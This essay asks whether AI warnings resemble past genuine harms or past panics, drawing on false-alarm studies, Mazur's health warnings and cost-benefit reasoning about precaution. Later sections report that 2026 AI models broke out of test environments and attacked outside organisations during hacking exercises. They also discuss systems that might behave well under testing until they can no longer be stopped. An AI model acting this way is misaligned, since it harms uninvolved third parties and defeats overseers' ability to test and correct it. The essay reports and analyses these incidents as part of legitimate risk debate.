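- Saccharin. From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The mechanism turned out to be irrelevant to humans.
- Food irradiation. American regulators withdrew approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after studies found harm in animals, and were slow to approve other foods. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers.
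- Southern corn leaf blight. The Department of Agriculture decided on extra planting in 1971 because it expected this crop disease to destroy much of the harvest again. The blight did return, but it did far less damage than the year before.

Only saccharin and irradiation are technologies. Hansen and Tickner also defend several of these decisions as reasonable on the evidence of the time. That is fair, because a precaution can be sensible even if it later proves unnecessary.

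### Why four in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

The 88 cases are a sample of critics' allegations of false alarms, and about 5% of them passed the researchers' test. This result doesn't show how often warnings are false, because that would require a list of all warnings, or at least of all precautionary rules, and nobody made one.

The definition also makes confirmed false positives rare. It counts the 32 undecided cases as "mistaken" false positives, meaning cases wrongly labelled as false positives, and it is very hard to establish that something is harmless. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The definition also excludes alarms on which no government acted, so a government that ignored every warning would have no regulatory false positives, even if every warning had been false.

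Putting the unregulated alarms back and leaving out the disputed categories gives at most 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, so at most about one alarm in three was false. That share isn't a base rate either. Some of the 15 alarms may have been right, since they include the one over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

The coffee case is especially relevant because coffee is a stock example in arguments about AI. Most of the Pessimists Archive would be excluded along with it. Its most popular entries include a century of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs, and a 1987 headline about students leaving computing as the "fad" faded, which is hardly a warning of harm. A few entries do involve governments, such as those on lawmakers targeting beepers and on New York's old ban on free legal advice over the radio. Even these would be unlikely to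 meet the second condition, because scientific panels don't rule on whether legal advice on the radio is harmless.

So the test would find very few false alarms in a collection made up almost entirely of them. This is acceptable for judging whether governments over-regulate, but the test excludes much of the evidence on how often public alarm is justified.

Unregulated alarms can also do harm. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine, so the chapter classifies the case as an unregulated alarm. But vaccination rates in Britain fell. The Scientific Alliance, a critic of the precautionary principle, complained in a commentary on Cambridge Network that children had caught dangerous diseases because their parents were needlessly frightened.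 The Alliance wrongly stated that the chapter treats the vaccine's safety as undecided, but it was right that the definition excludes such scares.

None of this supports Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". That comparison requires a count of missed warnings too, and the Late Lessons volumes only selected cases of them. Hansen and Tickner explain the scarcity of false positives by arguing that courts, slow procedures and pressure from industry make regulators reluctant to act on uncertain evidence. This explanation further weakens their conclusion, because regulatory false positives would then be rare no matter how many warnings were wrong.

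The study shows that critics who went looking for false alarms wrongly included ozone depletion, PCBs and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Someone who calls a past warning a mere panic may therefore be mistaken.

### Cox's criticism and the reply

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the idea of such a count excellent but argued that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". Their reasons included that a company had contaminated its own product, that nobody knew of a safe level of exposure, and that regulators had made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They also treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Criteria like these can make a non-existent risk look real, which might be why the study found so few false alarms.

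Some of the verdicts support Cox. The list counts monosodium glutamate as a real risk, but American regulators class this flavour enhancer as generally safe. The verdict on acid rain is harder to judge. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat in America. A government programme then found damage to some sensitive mountain forests, although most forests were not known to be affected. This finding shows that the risk was real, but not that it was as large as people had feared.

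Hansen and colleagues replied to Cox in the same issue of the journal, and the 2013 chapter returns to the objection. It concedes that judging the literature is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. It answers that the method is transparent enough for others to repeat, and that the main finding should hold with so many cases. The first answer is good, but the second is weaker because a large sample does not correct a consistently biased criterion. Still, Cox's objection is mostly about which risks count as real and which as undecided, and moving a case between those two groups would not make it a confirmed false alarm.

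### Mazur's thirty-one health warnings

Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, came closer to a fair sample in a 2004 book that examines 31 health warnings about technologies, including DDT, fluoridation, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. He took them from a list of controversial public issues between 1948 and 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had published in 1977. The sample is fairer because Lawless picked cases for being controversial, before scientists had settled many of them. Mazur judged the warnings with decades of hindsight and found that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

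For this kind of warning, 58% proved true, but the figure is rough. Even if the 31 cases had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Lawless's list also covers only warnings that became public controversies, and probably misses many that nobody noticed. A grant summary on Grantome that matches the project describes more than 40 case studies, so the pool was once larger. Still, nothing here suggests that alarms about technology are nearly all false or nearly all true.

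Mazur also looked for signs at the start of a controversy that separated true warnings from false ones. The clearest was the source. Warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also less likely to be true if they appeared when the news was already full of health threats.

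Warnings that journalists or campaigners had pushed hard were neither more nor less likely to be valid than those with routine coverage. This is evidence against treating heavy coverage as a sign that a warning is valid, and equally against treating hysteria as a sign of error, as Grady and Castro come close to doing when they describe a cycle that always ends with the fears fading.

These signs only make a warning more or less likely to be true. Resources for the Future, which published *True Warnings and False Alarms*, points out in its review of the book that DDT fits the signs badly. Rachel Carson, who made the case against the pesticide in *Silent Spring*, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her readers also remembered other recent alarms, including a true one about the drug thalidomide and a false one about weedkiller on cranberries.

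Another difficulty is that researchers who have studied the same episodes disagree about whether some alarms were false, so any base rate depends partly on who judges the cases. Hansen and Tickner took some of their cases from Mazur's book, and they list both the cranberry scare and electromagnetic fields as undecided. Mazur, however, holds that research does not support the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia.

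### What counts as a failed warning

Outside health, the disagreement is wider, and there is often no laboratory result to settle it. *The Doomers Were Right*, a blog post by algon33, argues that the predictions came true in several standard examples of foolish alarm. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce people's ability to recite long poems from memory, as Socrates had feared. The post also claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, which is a much stronger claim and needs evidence. It grants that the warnings were not wholly correct and that the benefits were worth the losses, but adds that people at the time might have weighed them differently.

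Whether past warnings about coffee count as false depends heavily on the wording, because there were several and they deserve different verdicts. Feifer, in *Coffee*, an episode of the Pessimists Archive podcast, recalls a pamphlet of 1674 in which the women of England supposedly complained that coffee had cost their husbands all interest in sex. It is safe to count that claim as false. But kings also feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and they had a point, at least about their own interests. Scott Alexander notes in a footnote to his essay on the coffee argument that people did organise in coffee houses before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

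Counting a warning as true whenever part of it happened is too lenient. Every popular technology changes something, so hardly any warning about one would fail. Hardly any would pass if the test were whether society collapsed. A fair count would need separate records of whether the predicted effect occurred, how large it was, and whether it did more harm than good. The effect the textile workers predicted largely occurred, but it probably did more harm than good only for the workers themselves.

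### The missing dataset

A proper list of past warnings could in principle settle part of this. *marcel2's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile past claims that a new technology would be catastrophic for society. The list would record whether people working on the technology shared the fear, and whether the claim could have survived scrutiny at the time. marcel2 had asked several people in AI safety, and none of them knew of such a dataset. Nobody appears to have built one since. Mazur's 31 cases come closest, but they cover only health hazards from a single period.

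How researchers chose the cases would matter more than how many they chose. They could take every warning that appeared in certain newspapers in certain years, and look up the outcomes only afterwards. Scoring the rigor of each warning is harder, because the argument looks better to someone who knows the warning came true. Ideally, the scorers would not know how the case ended, but that is difficult to arrange for a case as famous as asbestos.

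Predictions of human extinction would distort even a perfect list of past warnings, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. marcel2 mentions this as a minor point, but it means that every extinction warning on the list would be either false or still open, however great the danger had been.

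## Whether AI resembles the past harms or the past panics

Nobody has a fair count of past warnings, so that leaves asking which past cases AI resembles. This is a weaker guide than a base rate, because people tend to pick the resemblances that suit them. But some features of a warning affect how seriously to take it.

### Who is warning

In some famous scares, laypeople worried and experts reassured them. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, and leading physicists said it was safe. Scientists have also spent decades trying to correct exaggerated fears of nuclear power stations.

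Experts on AI have not offered the same reassurance. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who developed much of the science behind current AI, warn that it could cause human extinction. Company leaders warn too. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an essay that, in Semafor's summary, called disaster plausible but not inevitable. LeCun and Mitchell, who are also experts, disagree, so there is no consensus either way, but this open dispute is still very different from the collider case.

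Skeptics can answer that experts have led panics too. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting of trains was driving passengers mad, and Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist. Knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how society will respond to it. Mazur's finding that warnings from ordinary research did better than others helps only a little, since warnings about AI come from both research papers and campaigners. Expert alarm makes the warning about AI more credible than the one about bicycles, but it doesn't establish whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 50%.

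### Mechanism and evidence

Asbestos and leaded petrol had made workers ill before most of the warnings came, while an AI catastrophe is a forecast. The nearest precedent is the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland proposed a mechanism for its depletion in 1974, when no one had measured any damage, but other laboratories could check the chemical reactions involved. The argument for an AI catastrophe has four steps. People build systems far more capable than themselves, the systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend, they get enough resources to do great harm, and neither people nor other AI systems can stop them. Someone can accept the first step and doubt all the others.

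The events of 2026 are mostly evidence about whether AI systems do things their makers did not intend. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests, as Stanciuc recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

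Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks what it has been told is a practice target is less alarming than one that attacks a target it has identified as real.

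The UK government's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

This counts against Andreessen's assurance that AI is code people own and control, because these companies did not control the code they owned. None of it shows a model trying to take power.

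METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those with aims their makers did not intend) was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

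In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also rated the catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research as low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Skeptics can fairly quote both reviews, since outside evaluators who worry about AI agreed that the present danger is low. But a reassurance based on limited capabilities gets weaker as the models improve. The committee that studied leaded petrol gave a similarly conditional reassurance. Anthropic's own wording has already shifted a little. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible", and a year later the company called the risk low.

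### Harm to third parties

Judge Glock (Judge is his first name) is director of research at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. In Sellgren's podcast interview *Tech Panic, Then and Now* (2025), he proposes separating lead and CFCs from mere panics by asking whether a technology has externalities, which are harms that its users impose on other people without compensating them.

Glock thinks that AI "on first blush" has few externalities, since a person who uses it isn't necessarily affecting many others. Television, which critics once treated as a near-existential threat to America, also mostly affected the people who chose to watch it. By contrast, in Glock's example, someone with CFCs in the refrigerator could unknowingly be helping to blind cows in Argentina. Leaded petrol harmed everyone who breathed the air. Lawsuits could not have solved that problem, because if everybody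 loses two IQ points, nobody can say who should sue whom. The painkiller Vioxx, however, injured identifiable customers, who could sue its maker.

That reasonably describes someone asking a chatbot for a recipe, but nine months after the interview, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of a company that had no part in the test. This was a modest externality, and Glock could reply that lawsuits handle such cases well because both the victim and the responsible company are known. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts question whether the act covers the breaches.

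Human extinction would be the largest possible externality, and no one would survive to sue over it. By Glock's test, warnings that AI could cause extinction are therefore like the earlier warnings about lead and CFCs, while complaints that AI makes people lazy are like those about television.

Glock's test, however, identifies who would bear a harm, not whether the harm is real. A black hole at CERN would have killed everyone, but the warning about it was false. Asbestos mainly injured people who worked with it, and smoking mainly injures smokers, yet both warnings were true. The test is more useful for deciding whether a government should act on a true warning than for deciding which warnings are true.

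Glock accepts that AI might turn against its creators but objects to the remedies. Governments could tell companies not to put lead in petrol, but he sees no equally clear instruction that would prevent an AI disaster, and he considers a temporary pause absurd if nobody knows what to do during it. This is a serious objection to some policies, but a danger can be real before anyone knows how to prevent it.

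### What the companies stand to gain

The lead and tobacco industries denied that their products were dangerous, whereas AI companies often say that theirs could be. This difference can be interpreted in two ways.

When AI companies warn about their own products, one reading is that the warning deserves extra weight, because people rarely exaggerate the faults of what they sell. Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current in the 1880s, by contrast, warned the public about a rival's product. The other reading is that the warning is advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Strict rules could also burden smaller competitors more than the companies that asked for them. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement".

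One way to choose between these readings is to look at what the companies give up. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power and the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

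I don't think the speed is much evidence either way, since a cynic would keep building, and so would a sincere person who believed that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead.

Calvin also lists Anthropic's statement to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. So a company can warn about future AI in general while playing down a failure of its own product, much as the lead industry played down the harms of its products.

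This makes independent evidence valuable, but it is scarce. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and notes that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Anthropic could also veto METR's October review, much as the Ethyl Corporation could approve drafts of the government's research on leaded petrol. But Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the arrangement and report that Anthropic removed nothing and none of their conclusions changed.

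### Famine, grey goo and the bomb

Skeptics can also cite past warnings that did predict catastrophe, which are better comparisons for AI than the panics over bicycles and coffee. McKenzie's example is Ehrlich's failed forecast of famine. Forecasters of AI disaster could make the same mistake of extending a trend without accounting for how people respond. The reply is that food shortages raise prices, which gives people an early signal and rewards anyone who grows more. A dangerous AI system might not give such a signal.

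The fear of "grey goo" is a closer match. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build things molecule by molecule, and warned that versions able to copy themselves might consume the living world. By about 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected the technology within about ten years, warned of an arms race, and proposed that a single international body control development. The engineering turned out to be very difficult, and almost nobody now expects such machines to escape by accident.

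The resemblance to the AI debate is obvious, down to some of the people. Yudkowsky took the nanotechnology danger seriously as well. (Drexler, for his part, has argued that advanced AI need not consist of agents with goals of their own, and that fears of a takeover are overrated.)

The grey goo forecast failed because nobody could build the self-replicating machines it described, so nobody learned whether they would have been dangerous. People have built AI, and it keeps improving, so grey goo was a much better precedent for AI twenty years ago than it is now. It still somewhat weakens the later steps of the argument that AI could kill everyone, such as how an AI system would get the physical means to do so, because those steps could face an equally large obstacle that nobody has noticed.

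Glock compares AI with nuclear weapons, which everyone agreed could end civilisation. They have not been used on a mass scale, and by his figure the number of warheads has fallen by about 90% from its peak. He considers AI more manageable than nuclear weapons. However, governments reduced the nuclear danger by taking it seriously and negotiating treaties, so the example supports precaution at least as well as calm. Avoiding a disaster once is also weak evidence about how likely it was.

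Some skeptics add that the warnings about AI have already failed. Glock points out that civilisation has not ended in the years since a 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, but the letter did not predict that it would. Hinton said the same year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043.

### Trial and error

The best argument for expecting AI to turn out well is that people made most technologies safe by fixing them after accidents. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the tangle of electric wires above a New York street. The outraged public demanded that the companies bury the wires. People could see what had gone wrong and fix it, so they didn't have to foresee every fault of electricity.

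Learning from accidents works when the early ones are small enough to survive, when people can trace the cause, and when they can still change the technology afterwards. Several of the European Environment Agency's cases did not meet one of these conditions. With asbestos, the long delay before people fell ill hid the cause, and with CFCs, the damage outlasts the ban by decades.

The incidents of 2026 partly support the optimists. The damage was limited, and people responded. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. The UK institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests. If AI improves in small steps, each new model should fail in ways only slightly worse than the last, and people can use other AI systems to help contain it.

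But the correction was slower than it should have been. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from test environments, as Sabin reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

The deeper objection is that a capable system with unwanted aims would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Electrical wiring is no safer during an inspection than at other times, but such a system might be, so passing a series of tests would be weak evidence of its safety. The first serious failure might then be one that people could not correct. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited because its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and because their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

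The disagreement, then, is about whether AI failures will grow gradually and stay visible. So far they mostly have, which is evidence for the optimists. But that evidence comes from systems people can still correct, so it may not apply to the systems the warning is about, which people couldn't correct.

### When precaution pays

Nobody has to settle that dispute before deciding whether to take precautions. A simple rule is that a precaution pays when the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss that the precaution would avoid, is greater than its cost:

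*probability × avoidable loss > cost*

The downsides of a precaution include any benefits people give up. Glock's point about remedies also applies, because a precaution that would not work prevents no loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology would do $100 billion of damage if a warning about it were true, and that a $1 billion precaution would prevent $50 billion of that damage. The precaution is worth its cost if the warning has more than a 2% chance of being true. If 95% of such warnings are false, this one has a 5% chance of being true, and the expected saving is $2.5 billion, which is more than the precaution costs. Someone who took the precaution for twenty such warnings would expect to spend $20 billion, including $19 billion on false warnings, and prevent $50 billion of damage, for a net gain of $30 billion.

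The false-alarm rate still matters. If 99% of the warnings were false, the expected saving would be only $0.5 billion, and the precaution would not be worth taking. But even if most warnings are false, it does not follow that people should ignore them.

The usual reply is that this rule can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. If someone values the avoidable loss at $1,000 trillion and gives it a probability of one in 100,000, the rule justifies spending up to $10 billion. If the probability is one in 10 million, the limit falls to $100 million, and nobody can tell such tiny probabilities apart by argument. The man who sued over the collider could have used the same reasoning. An opponent of precaution could also use it, by imagining that delaying AI would forfeit a cure for a future plague that would otherwise kill everyone.

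I think this is a good objection to relying on tiny, invented probabilities. It has much less force if there is independent evidence that the chance of disaster is at least a few percent. Many of the experts who warn about AI believe there is, and the skeptics deny it. The evidence needed also depends on the precaution. Outside testing of new models is cheap and easy to reverse, so a fairly small probability could justify it. A worldwide halt to AI development would cost far more and might not hold, so its supporters need much stronger evidence that the danger is real and that a halt would reduce it.
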